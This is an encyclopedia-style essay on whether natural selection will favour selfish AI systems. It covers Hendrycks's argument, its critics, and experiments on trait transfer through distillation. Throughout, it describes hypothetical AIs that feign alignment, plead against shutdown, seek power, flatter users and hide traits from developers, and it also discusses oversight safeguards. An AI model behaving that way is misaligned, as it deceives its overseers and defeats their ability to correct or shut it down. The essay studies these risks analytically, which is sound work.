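# Evolutionary and sociobiological analogies for the future of artificial intelligence

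## What are natural selection and sociobiology?

Evolutionary analogies for artificial intelligence (AI) use the biology of natural selection and animal social behaviour to predict how AI systems will change and how they will treat people. Some researchers argue that competition will act on AI systems much as natural selection acts on organisms, and will favour systems that spread themselves to the detriment of people. Others reply that the analogy is misleading because engineers design AI systems, or breed them as farmers breed cattle. Versions of the analogy go back to the 1860s. Judging it requires knowing the few conditions that natural selection needs to operate.

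Natural selection is change in a population that happens because some heritable variants leave more successors than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells one of Darwin's examples, in which wolves with longer legs catch more prey. These wolves starve less often and leave more pups, which inherit the long legs, so long legs become common over many generations.

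### Lewontin's three conditions

The standard statement of what the process needs goes back to Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970). Lewontin, a geneticist, later reworded it, and Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, works mainly from the later version:

1. Variation: members of the population differ in some trait.
2. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
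3. Differential fitness: different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

None of the three conditions requires genes. Lewontin noted that offspring could resemble their parents because of ordinary genetics, other material in the cell, or culture, and the population would still evolve. His examples range from molecules to whole communities of species. In one, Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA in a tube with raw materials and a copying enzyme, and copying errors produced variants. When the tube also held a chemical that interferes with copying, a resistant variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. So a variant's fitness depends partly on its surroundings.

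Natural selection also does not require scarcity, although Darwin came to the idea by reading Malthus on overpopulation. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use will still change in proportion if one divides faster than the other.

Lewontin's 1970 wording required fitness itself to be heritable, which is stricter than necessary. Godfrey-Smith points out that if tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if height makes no difference to anyone's success from then on. He also shows that simply counting offspring can mislead. If every individual splits into two, but type A does so daily and type B every other day, each individual leaves two offspring, so the types are equally fit by that count. Yet A multiplies by 2 each day and B by only about 1.41, so A takes over. It is safer to treat fitness as the rate at which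 copies of a variant enter the population. That seems especially true of software, where making a copy can take seconds and making a new version can take months.

### The Price equation

Biologists put the same idea into algebra with an equation that George Price published in the early 1970s. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it reads:

W ΔZ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the value of some trait in member i of the population, and wᵢ is the number of offspring that member leaves. Z and W are the population averages of zᵢ and wᵢ, and ΔZ is the change in Z over one generation. Cov is covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. E is an average, and Δzᵢ is the difference between member i's trait value and the average among its offspring. The average trait shifts because members with more of the trait leave more offspring (the selection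 term, Cov) and because offspring differ from their parents (the transmission term, E).

For example, a population of agents might be half cautious and half bold. Cautious agents leave 1.0 successors on average and bold ones 1.2, and successors are exact copies. If z is 1 for a bold agent and 0 for a cautious one, its average Z is the bold share, 0.5. Average fitness W is 1.1. The covariance of w and z is the average of their product, 0.6, minus the product of their averages, 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55. Dividing the difference, 0.05, by W gives about 0.045, so the bold share rises from 50% to about 54.5% in one generation. It reaches about 71% after five generations, 86% after ten and 97% after twenty.

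Each cautious agent replaces itself, so their number stays the same, but by the tenth generation they make up 14% of a much larger population. Their share falls quickly while both types are common and more slowly as the variation runs out. In the eleventh generation it falls by only 2 percentage points.

Perfect copying kept the transmission term at zero. If one in ten successors of bold agents were cautious, that term would be 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1) = −0.06, which outweighs the 0.05 from selection, and the bold share would fall to 49.1%. At one in twelve, the two terms cancel and the bold share does not change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Samir Okasha still counts such a case as natural selection, because selection is at work and something else offsets it.

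The Price equation follows from the definitions of an average and a covariance, so it holds for any population but can't be used by itself to make forecasts. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, describes it as a notation for splitting change into parts. Anyone who applies it to AI still has to find out which traits are correlated with being copied and how faithfully successors inherit them.

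### Selfish genes and selfish organisms

Lewontin's conditions can hold at several levels at once, such as genes within an organism and organisms within a population, and selection at one level can oppose selection at another. Normally, when an animal carries two versions of a gene, each version ends up in half of its sperm or eggs. Lewontin lists variants that break this rule, called segregation distorters. Suppose a distorter gets into 90% of its carriers' sperm and eggs but reduces their number of offspring by a fifth. While it is rare, it passes on 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 copies for every 0.5 that a normal version passes on in an animal without the distorter, so it spreads even though it leaves the animals worse off. In house mice, distorters of this kind kill or sterilise animals that inherit two copies, and a small population can die out if a sterilising version becomes universal.

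Cases like these helped motivate the gene-centred view that Richard Dawkins made famous in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Dawkins distinguished replicators, which are anything that has copies, from vehicles, the organisms through which most replicators have their effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, he took vehicles to be the immediate targets of selection, although it is the genes that persist afterwards.

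A gene is "selfish" if its effects increase the number of its own copies at the expense of rival versions. The word doesn't imply that the gene has motives. An organism is selfish if its behaviour benefits itself at a cost to others. A distorter is selfish in the genetic sense even though it damages the animal that carries it. A gene can also spread by making its carrier generous, provided the generosity mostly reaches other carriers of the same gene. The genetic sense is the useful one for AI. In this sense, a system's behaviour is selfish if it spreads the system's own design at the expense of others, whatever the system intends.

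Godfrey-Smith argues that selection does not require Dawkins's replicators, which are supposed to pass on their structure more or less intact. Parent and offspring need only be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. New AI models are seldom exact copies of old ones, but on this view that does not rule out selection among them.

### Sociobiology and the puzzle of helping

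Sociobiology is the branch of evolutionary biology that explains social behaviour by natural selection. It developed in the 1960s, and its best-known book is *Sociobiology: The New Synthesis* (1975) by the entomologist Edward O. Wilson. The book's final chapter extended the approach to humans and drew lasting political criticism.

The field's central problem was why animals help one another. *Sociobiology*, an encyclopedia entry by a different Wilson, the philosopher Robert A. Wilson, gives two standard examples. Many bees and ants belong to sterile castes that work for the colony. In some flocks a bird stands sentinel, which protects the others but makes the sentinel more likely to be eaten. The earlier arithmetic shows why this is puzzling. If birds that keep watch have fitness 1.0 and birds that feed while others watch have 1.2, the watchers fall from half the flock to 14% in ten generations,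 even though every bird is safer for having them.

A benefit to the whole group doesn't close the gap between 1.0 and 1.2, because everyone shares it, although many biologists had used it to explain why helping survives. William Hamilton and Robert Trivers offered explanations that do close the gap. Hamilton proposed kin selection, in which animals help relatives that are likely to carry the same genes, so the genes behind the helping can spread even if the helper has no young. Trivers proposed reciprocal altruism, in which the helper gets the favour back later. In both cases, the covariance between helping and genetic success can turn positive.

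George Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) and Dawkins's book then persuaded many biologists that such accounts made group selection unnecessary. Group-level explanations have since returned in a more careful form, partly because of the Price equation. Biologists can rearrange it into separate terms for selection between groups and selection within groups, then compare their sizes.

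### How developers make and copy an AI model

Whether any of this applies to AI depends on how AI systems are made. A current model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of values called weights. Developers typically start with random weights and have the network predict text, one fragment at a time. After each batch of predictions, a procedure called gradient descent calculates how to adjust each weight to reduce the error, then changes them all slightly. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempts, and further small changes to the weights make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

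The resulting model is a file, which a company deploys by copying it to many machines and running many instances at once. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites OpenAI's report of running roughly 10,000 agents concurrently on one mathematics problem in September 2026. A later model may start from the same weights, learn from the older model's outputs (distillation), or inherit only data, code and training methods. A lineage is a line of systems that inherit any of these from one another.

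Lo and Zhao think that AI systems increasingly meet the conditions for natural selection: lineages replicate through deployment and distillation, vary through training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention. That is hard to dispute on Lewontin's definition, though the definition is easy to satisfy. The variation is unusual. Copying a file is normally exact, so almost all differences between models come from training and design, which people steer towards a goal. Godfrey-Smith writes that selection can act on such directed variation, although it may then explain less of the result than it does when variation is random. Harris (2026) observes in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that humans, for now, also control the computers and so decide which systems multiply.

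Training also resembles natural selection mathematically. Frank rewrites the selection term of the Price equation as the spread of a trait in the population multiplied by the slope of fitness against that trait. If the population clusters tightly around one set of values, the slope becomes a gradient, and the formula has the same form as a step of gradient descent. But gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights, and an ordinary training run has no population of rival networks leaving different numbers of successors. The shared algebra is therefore not enough to tell whether training produces the kinds of traits that evolution produces.

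### From Butler to artificial life

People began applying Darwin's theory to machines within a year of *On the Origin of Species*. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of these ideas, starts with the American botanist Asa Gray, who in July 1860 explained natural selection by comparing it to the development of boats. Owners alter their boats, keep the best sorts for each use and let the others go out of service, until one primitive boat has given rise to skiffs, scows and sloops.

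In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a young Englishman running sheep in New Zealand, sent the Christchurch newspaper The Press a letter entitled *Darwin Among the Machines*. He proposed that "subservience to the use of man" had played the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. This is selective breeding, in which people decide which variants to copy. Butler nevertheless expected the breeders to become the inferior race, writing that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". People would become to the machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought the machines would probably be kind, because they would need humans to feed them, repair them and produce their young. He also saw that this reason for kindness would disappear if machines ever grew reproductive organs of their own, and he closed by calling for the destruction of every machine. Commentators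 still disagree about whether he meant to support Darwin or to criticise him.

Butler's view of machines kept changing. In an 1865 letter he treated them as extensions of the human body. Taylor and Dorin (2018) recount in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* that his novel *Erewhon* (1872) instead described machines that evolve as parasites on their makers. The market drives this evolution, since people see a profit in machines that "breed better and better".

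Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, imagined machines evolving without a breeder. In a talk to a Cambridge discussion club around 1867, he described a learning machine, built of wheels and bands, that could make others like itself. The descendants would vary slightly by accident, and those best at supplying themselves with fuel would stay active longest. This is blind selection, meaning natural selection in which no foresighted agent picks the variants. Marshall thought the process might even help such machines evolve cooperation and sympathy, a problem sociobiology took up about a century later. His paper was not published until 1994, and the theme appeared mostly in fiction, from George Eliot's unconscious successors to humanity (1879) to the self-manufacturing killer robots of Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953).

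Computers let people try the idea. *Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015) traces the first substantial theory to John von Neumann's work on self-reproducing machines in the late 1940s, and the first substantial experiments to Nils Aall Barricelli, who worked in von Neumann's group at Princeton between 1953 and 1956. For the next thirty years, most researchers used evolution as a practical tool for optimisation. A workshop in 1987 revived the older ambition under the name "artificial life".

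As part of that revival, the physicist J. Doyne Farmer and his co-author Alletta Belin (1991) predicted in *Artificial Life* that within fifty to a hundred years people would design organisms that then reproduce and evolve into something else. Their closest existing example was the computer virus, which met most of their criteria for life but still evolved mainly through human programmers. They expected later forms to change very fast because their evolution would be partly Lamarckian, meaning that a designer could write an improvement directly into the next generation instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. The designers would be human at first, but machines could gain control over their own blueprints as they became more intelligent.

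A 2025 survey, *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, quotes this forecast as an example of the field's early hype and notes that artificial life researchers have since become more modest. Some of the details have proved more accurate than that suggests. Farmer and Belin guessed that computers would roughly match the processing power of a human brain by about 2025, though they warned that their estimate of the brain's power could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. They also thought that people would shape the "innate drives" of artificial organisms only at the start. After that, they expected economic and political pressure to push the machines towards human levels of ability and beyond, possibly into competition with humans. They thought the economic incentive was strong enough to make artificial life inevitable.

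## Why might competition favour selfish AI systems?

Farmer and Belin expected economic pressure to make machines more capable. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, thinks that it will also make them selfish. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reasons as follows:

1. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, because companies and militaries that compete hard have little freedom to put safety first.
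2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. It sometimes produces helpers, as in ants, but Hendrycks argues that kinship and reciprocity would lead AIs to help one another more than people.
3. So the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

In slides with the same title, Hendrycks (2024) kept the "may" in the first premise but made a stronger headline claim, that natural selection "will dominate the selection of the most influential AIs".

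He illustrates the process with a story in which companies give AI agents goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, and constraints, such as "don't break the law". The agents do well for months, so the companies stop checking their work and let them make bigger decisions. Firms that keep people in charge lose to firms that don't. Eventually AIs design the next AIs, a generation takes minutes instead of months, and the original developers' intentions stop mattering.

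In Hendrycks's account, competition can favour selfish AI systems even if nobody, including the AIs, wants that outcome. He starts with a population of systems, whereas many earlier accounts of AI risk start with a training flaw that gives one very powerful system the wrong goal. If he is right, aligning one system is not enough, because a less careful developer can release a more selfish rival that outcompetes it.

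### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks defines selfishness by its effects, as the gene-centred view does, so an AI can be selfish without intending to be. His example is the lion that kills cubs fathered by rivals. The lion does not understand genetics, but a male that cared for every cub would father fewer of his own.

This definition is broad. Hendrycks counts as selfish an AI that pretends to share its developers' goals until it is strong enough to stop, one that persuades people to keep it by pleading "please don't turn me off!", and one that automates a task and leaves someone jobless. By that last standard, a spreadsheet that replaced a bookkeeper was also selfish. The claim that "the most influential AIs will be selfish" could therefore be true without being very alarming, because a catastrophe requires the deceptive and power-seeking kinds of selfishness.

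He expects certain traits to recur in separate AI lineages, much as eyes and teeth evolved several times in animals:

- Being useful, which leads people to adopt a system.
- Appearing useful. People who grade AI answers reward what they believe to be true, so a model can gain by telling them what they expect to hear.
- Self-preservation. If one system is easy to switch off and another has worked its way into a company's daily operations, the second is more likely to be running next year.
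- Power-seeking, since a system with more resources and influence can achieve more for its owner and promote its own adoption.

Unlike the others on the list, usefulness can spread a system by benefiting the people who choose it. So we can't tell from the list alone whether selection will be good or bad for users.

Hendrycks's most specific argument is that looser constraints give an agent more options. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything that an agent with the rule "never break the law" can do, and more. If it uses the extra options only when they benefit it, it should do at least as well. This is sound if the agent judges its chances correctly and nobody treats it differently for having the looser rule. But customers may prefer an agent that they know can't cheat, in which case the agent with the stricter rule would win business.

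Whether selfish systems spread also depends on enforcement. Suppose that agents that cut corners multiply 4% faster per generation than honest ones, but regulators catch and shut down 1% of them each generation. Their relative fitness is 1.04 × 0.99, or about 1.03, so they spread. If regulators catch 5%, their relative fitness falls to about 0.99 and they become rarer. The break-even point is just under 4%. The penalty could be much harsher than in this example, because copies of a model share weights and a company that catches one copy cheating can withdraw them all.

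Even with a relative fitness of 1.03, unscrupulous agents would need about 75 generations to grow from half the population to nine tenths. At two model generations a year, that would take nearly 40 years. An advantage this small is an urgent concern only if generations get much shorter, as they do in Hendrycks's scenario once AIs build their own successors.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve current models as purchasing chatbots for companies. Under identical conditions, the models' rates of compliance with a regulation differed by up to 46 percentage points. Stating the penalty for a violation could also lead a model to treat a legal duty as a cost-benefit calculation that favoured breaking it, which is close to how Hendrycks's hypothetical agent reasons. The experiment did not test whether companies would adopt the less compliant models more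 widely.

### Are AIs fitter than people?

Hendrycks also compares AIs with humans. Microprocessors run between a million and a billion times faster than neurons, so at the low end an AI could do 11 days' worth of thinking for every second a person thinks. AIs could also share knowledge across enormous groups, and they can copy themselves exactly, whereas a human takes nine months to produce a child and about 20 more years to raise and educate it. Hendrycks treats automation as a sign that selection already favours AIs.

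Most of these comparisons concern ability rather than fitness. A chess program that can beat every human still has only as many copies as people choose to install. Greater ability leads to greater fitness if AIs control the computers and money needed for copying, or if people keep giving them these resources because it is profitable. That could well happen, but processor speeds are not evidence that it will.

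### Do AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions?

Hendrycks argues that AIs will meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, though he calls heredity "retention". As of 2026, this is easy to confirm for open models, which anyone can download and modify.

AI systems vary. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository. By 2026 the repository held more than three million, most of them modified, distilled or merged versions of a few base models, according to *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026).

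AI models also leave very different numbers of successors. Laufer and colleagues trace a family of 147 models descended from IBM's Granite 3.1. The original has 18 direct offspring, only two of which have offspring. Popularity can also change quickly. In January 2025, Meta's models had 37.4% of usage on the platforms that *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks. By August they had none, after a new version, Llama 4, did badly and a series of Chinese developers took over.

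To test for heredity, Laufer and colleagues compared the descriptions that developers attach to their models, such as licences, languages and tasks. Models from the same family resemble each other more than random pairs do, which is enough to meet Godfrey-Smith's version of the heredity condition. Two models adapted from the same parent are, on average, more like each other than like their parent. Developers tend to make the same changes, such as narrowing a multilingual model to English or replacing a restrictive licence with a permissive one. These changes fall under the transmission term of the Price equation, because offspring differ from their parents in a consistent direction. They would occur even if every model had the same number of successors.

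Licences and language labels say little about whether a model will deceive anyone. Experiments on distillation come closer to testing whether behaviour is heritable.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they call subliminal learning. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes the experiments. The researchers prompted a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to have a favourite animal or tree, had it produce number sequences, and trained a student model on the numbers alone. The student named the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. Students of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative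 associations. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student were the same underlying model.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, ran ten rounds of training to test whether a trait would last in a lineage of models, which a single round can't show. They trained three copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to favour owls. Each copy generated number sequences, which the researchers used to train a fresh copy of the original model, and they repeated this process with each new copy. The first copies mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% after one generation and 21.1% after ten. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

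After the initial drop, the preference for owls lost about a tenth of its strength per generation. While owl-loving lineages were rare, they would have to multiply about 11% faster than others to keep the population's average preference steady. Typical lineages might need a larger advantage, since the researchers chose two of their three starting models because they produced unusually usable data.

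When Vo and colleagues removed the model's default system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity still showed a shift in the owl direction. A developer who selected models only by their answers could keep a hidden trait like this in a lineage without knowing.

It is unclear how often this would happen in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. Vo and colleagues also used a version of LoRA. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on context. In one LoRA test, student models mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training but only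 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) nevertheless produced the effect while training all the weights of a much smaller model. They also found far weaker transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed more of the trait than every control, and in those cases the median gain was 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

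AI models do seem to have a hidden channel of heredity, and it works best between close relatives. Hendrycks's argument doesn't depend on this channel, because copying a file is already near-perfect heredity. But the channel is one way a trait that no developer chose could survive a change of model. The trait still faded in the owl lineages, so a trait passed on this way would need some advantage to spread.

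### Which way does selection push?

Lewontin's conditions guarantee that some variants will spread, but do not determine which ones. Hendrycks writes that, since the conditions assure natural selection, the only open question is its intensity. I think this skips the most important step. The argument requires a positive covariance between selfishness and copying, meaning that more selfish AIs tend to be copied more. If the covariance were negative, more intense competition would make AIs less selfish more quickly.

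His evidence that it is positive comes partly from animals such as lions and cuckoos, and partly from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Neural networks replaced programs of this kind because they perform better, although nobody fully understands how they reach their decisions. Competition did erode a property that helps with safety in this case, but opacity is very different from deceit, and developers did not adopt neural networks because they were opaque.

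The example shows how selfishness might spread without being an advantage. A harmful trait can spread along with a useful one if the two share a cause. Biologists call these correlated traits. For example, if the training that makes agents persistent also makes them more willing to deceive, buyers who want persistence will get deception too. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports an experiment designed to demonstrate such linked changes. In it, new AI agents replaced those that went bankrupt.

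A convincing test would compare AIs that are equally capable and cost the same but differ in their willingness to deceive. It would measure how many customers adopt each one, how many successors developers build from it, and whether those successors inherit the trait. It would need to run long enough for victims to discover the deceit and react. Simulated businesses don't yet provide such a test. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but performed worse. However, Anthropic also found it somewhat easier to manipulate than the previous version, so honesty may not explain its worse performance.

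### People choose which AIs to copy

In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen objected to the missing step. He complained that Hendrycks offered a string of verbal arguments on a subject where biology and economics have plenty of formal models, and he wanted a model that included two assumptions.

At least early on, people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, just as they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Some buyers may want a ruthless agent, but Cowen doubts that most do, because most employers don't look for ruthless assistants.

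People can also give AIs contracts. Economists have long studied how a principal, such as an employer, can motivate an agent whose work is hard to observe. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the employer can let it bear all the gains and losses from its work, so it has every reason to work well. An agent that dislikes risk will shirk somewhat even under the best available contract. If AIs shirked completely, people might stop investing in them, and the shirkers would die out.

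The contract argument depends on an AI wanting something that its employer controls and that the AI can't simply take. This may not hold for very capable systems, and Cowen limits his claim to the early part of the process. His point about pleasing people is harder to answer, because it gives a reason to expect selection against selfishness. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive, even sycophantic, which is the opposite of selfish.

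Hendrycks expects sycophancy too, but he considers it a danger. A model that gives users bad advice but flatters them into keeping their subscriptions spreads its design while harming them. It is selfish in his sense even if it doesn't want to dominate anyone. So people can choose every AI themselves and still end up with selfish ones, if what pleases them differs enough from what is good for them. He compares this to Volkswagen, which built cars that ran cleanly only during emissions tests.

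He also replies that people have little freedom in choosing AIs. If a company must adopt the most competitive AI or go out of business, competition determines its choice, and he concludes that nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, whose reply is introduced in *the selfish machine*, think breeding is a better comparison. Even if Hendrycks is right that competition dictates the choice, Cowen can still question whether it forces companies to choose ruthless AIs, since companies also compete to be trusted.

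Researchers have since built some of the models Cowen asked for. In one, Lo and Zhao find that mutual benefit is not enough for alignment to survive competition, because the lineage that practises it must also gain an advantage over those that don't. That supports Hendrycks's worry about good intentions, but it doesn't rule out people supplying the advantage. Cowen also asked what justified Hendrycks's estimate that the probability of doom was above 80%. The 2023 argument doesn't come close to supporting a number that high, because it includes no estimate of how strongly selfishness and copying are correlated.

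### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks proposes ways to make selfish AIs spread less and to reduce the competition that favours them. He starts with the objectives that developers use in training. To avoid locking in one contested set of values, an AI could simulate a "moral parliament", in which delegates for different ethical theories bargain and vote. A theory that people think 40% likely to be true would get 40% of the delegates.

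Objectives can't remove selfishness that an AI shows only when nobody is checking, so Hendrycks also wants safeguards inside the system. One is an "artificial conscience", a separate module that would block immoral actions an agent is considering. Other tools would inspect the network for deceptive plans. He is less confident that making AIs report their beliefs honestly would help, because selection could favour AIs that sincerely believe their harmful plans are safe.

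For safeguards outside the AI system, he recommends regulation like that of aviation, where the US regulator approves aircraft designs before they enter service. He also recommends international treaties and groups of AIs that restrain other AIs. He expects each measure to have gaps and hopes that the others will cover them.

His closing recommendations are more sweeping. He wants more safety research, and he wants society to avoid giving AIs rights for several decades because rights would limit people's ability to decide which AIs persist. He would also avoid building AIs that can suffer. He urges companies and countries to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to "extinguish competitive pressures".

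Ending competition is probably the least achievable of these, and it may be unnecessary. In the earlier example, selection reversed direction when regulators caught 5% of cheating agents instead of 1%, even though companies competed as hard as before. Inspection and enforcement would help in the same way, provided they catch selfish behaviour instead of teaching AIs to hide it.

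## Is AI development closer to natural selection or to breeding?

The philosophers Maarten Boudry of Ghent University and Simon Friederich of the University of Groningen think breeding is a better comparison for AI development than evolution in the wild, because regulators who shut down cheating agents and customers who avoid them help decide which AI systems get copied, just as farmers decide which cattle breed. In *The Selfish Machine?*, their 2024 reply to Hendrycks in *Philosophical Studies*, they agree with him that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions and that AIs which evolved as wild animals do could be very dangerous, but they doubt that AI is evolving that way.

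In a plain-language version from 2025, Boudry says that Friederich was much more worried about AI than he was, and that they had spent years trying to persuade each other. Friederich now worries less about evolution producing selfish AIs, though he still fears other scenarios. Boudry now takes the evolutionary scenarios more seriously.

Their paper does not address instrumental convergence, the argument that a system with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and gather resources, however it was produced. So even if they are right, they have ruled out only one way AI could become dangerous.

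### Darwinian spaces

Lewontin's conditions sort populations into those that can evolve by natural selection and those that can't. In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith placed populations on several scales instead, which together make up a "Darwinian space". O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, lists five of them:

- Fidelity of heredity. If offspring resemble their parents too little, useful traits disappear faster than selection can accumulate them.
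- Abundance of variation.
- Competition, or how far one member's reproduction comes at the expense of another's.
- Smoothness of the fitness landscape, meaning that small changes in a trait make small differences to fitness. If the landscape is rugged, populations get stuck on poor designs.
- Dependence on intrinsic character. A wolf that thrives because of its long legs scores high. If survival depends on where lightning strikes, change is random.

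Populations that score high on these scales are paradigm cases, able to evolve complex new structures. Others are marginal. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of the cells in a worker ant. They meet the minimal conditions because they vary, divide and pass on mutations, but they have very little potential to evolve further.

Populations can also become less Darwinian. When single cells joined to form bodies, a cell's long-term success came to depend mostly on whether it was in the line that produces eggs and sperm, and much less on its own vigour. Godfrey-Smith calls this "de-Darwinizing". The philosopher Daniel Dennett extended the idea to culture, which he thought became less Darwinian as people began to plan it. Boudry and Friederich extend it to AI.

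O'Connor warns that the scales are hard to use for measurement. A landscape that is moderately smooth everywhere could get the same average score as one that is half flat and half rugged, although populations would evolve differently on them. Godfrey-Smith handles this by using only rough scores such as "high" and "low". The scales can therefore show where the comparison between AI and wild evolution is weak, but they can't measure how Darwinian AI is overall.

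### Placing AI on the scales

AI development combines very accurate copying with frequent, deliberate change. Boudry and Friederich cite an error rate in animal and plant cells of at most about one error per ten billion DNA letters copied. Model files normally copy exactly, but making a new model from an old one introduces many changes. In 320,065 parent-child pairs on Hugging Face, Laufer and colleagues found that the child had a different licence from its parent 15% of the time. They could rank the 20 most common licences so that 84% of the changes ran in the same direction along the ranking, compared with about half if the changes had been random.

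AI can also change much more from one version to the next than animals do from parent to offspring. Most genetic changes are small, though a single mutation can occasionally give an animal an extra limb. Engineers can replace a whole design at once, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that they can rewrite and recombine an agent's software components almost arbitrarily. A team that knows roughly what a better design looks like can build it directly, without needing every intermediate version to succeed. In that case, the team's knowledge explains more of the result than selection does.

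Boudry and Friederich add that AI developers borrow heavily from one another, which mixes their systems' lines of descent, so they think natural selection "loses traction". This is probably the weakest of their contrasts. As they acknowledge, bacteria swap genes too, and antibiotic resistance spreads partly in this way. Laufer and colleagues found that, among open models, mergers of two or more parents are considerably rarer than other kinds of descent, although their data do not capture borrowed ideas. Borrowing mainly changes what is under selection, since a training technique can spread to every company even if the model that introduced it is soon forgotten.

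How widely an AI model spreads may depend fairly little on its intrinsic character. A mediocre model that comes preinstalled on a billion phones will run more often than a better one that doesn't. The more distribution deals determine which models spread, the less selection influences how models behave.

Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference from natural selection is that intelligent agents direct the process. Developers direct variation when they choose training data, and selection when they choose which model to release. Selection matters more, because a breeder who keeps only docile animals will get docile animals even if every mutation is random.

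In *SFI Cultural Evolution Workshop* (2014), Godfrey-Smith proposed three scales for culture that suit AI better than the biological ones: how well people understand what they are passing on, how centralised the society is, and how large the jumps are. Culture is more Darwinian when all three are low. AI scores high on the last two, because a handful of companies build the leading models and sometimes make large jumps. It scores somewhere in the middle on understanding, because developers understand their training methods far better than the resulting networks. AI companies also seem to fit Godfrey-Smith's point that a highly centralised society can still change by trial and error, but then resembles a single learning animal more than an evolving population.

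Selection still matters when people choose intelligently. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* reports another of Godfrey-Smith's arguments, that once a useful variant is common, more people can discover the next improvement to it. The AI systems that spread therefore affect which ones developers build next, even if every step is deliberate.

### A shift of meaning

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. Under Lewontin's conditions, AI development counts as natural selection only in the broad sense, which includes breeding. But his evidence that natural selection produces selfishness comes from animals such as lions and cuckoos, which evolved by blind selection. Cocker spaniels also evolved by natural selection in the broad sense, but they are not known to be ruthless.

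Hendrycks anticipates the distinction between natural selection and breeding in an appendix, where he cites Godfrey-Smith's view that it has no theoretical importance within biology. Boudry and Friederich accept this, because Lewontin's conditions apply equally to wolves and spaniels. But predicting whether a puppy will bite requires knowing whether natural selection or breeding produced it. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* similarly argues that "Darwinian" can always be defined broadly enough to cover cultural change, so what matters is whether the label is useful.

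Hendrycks could reply that he means selfishness in the genetic sense. In that sense, one could say that spaniel genes use floppy ears to manipulate breeders. Boudry and Friederich call such descriptions gratuitous, since the breeders' taste already explains the ears. Selfishness in this sense is also not alarming in itself.

The accusation is fair, but whether selection favours selfishness depends more on the covariance between selfishness and being copied than on whether the selection is blind. Blind selection also produced sterile ants that work for their colony, and breeders have produced fighting dogs. Breeding gives people a chance to make that covariance negative, if they want to and can recognise selfishness.

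### Methodical and unconscious selection

Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with breeding, to prepare readers for natural selection, which has no breeder. He distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a goal, from unconscious selection, in which people favour the animals they like best. His example of the latter is a man who breeds from his best pointers because he wants good dogs. The man doesn't intend to alter the breed, but over many generations owners like him do.

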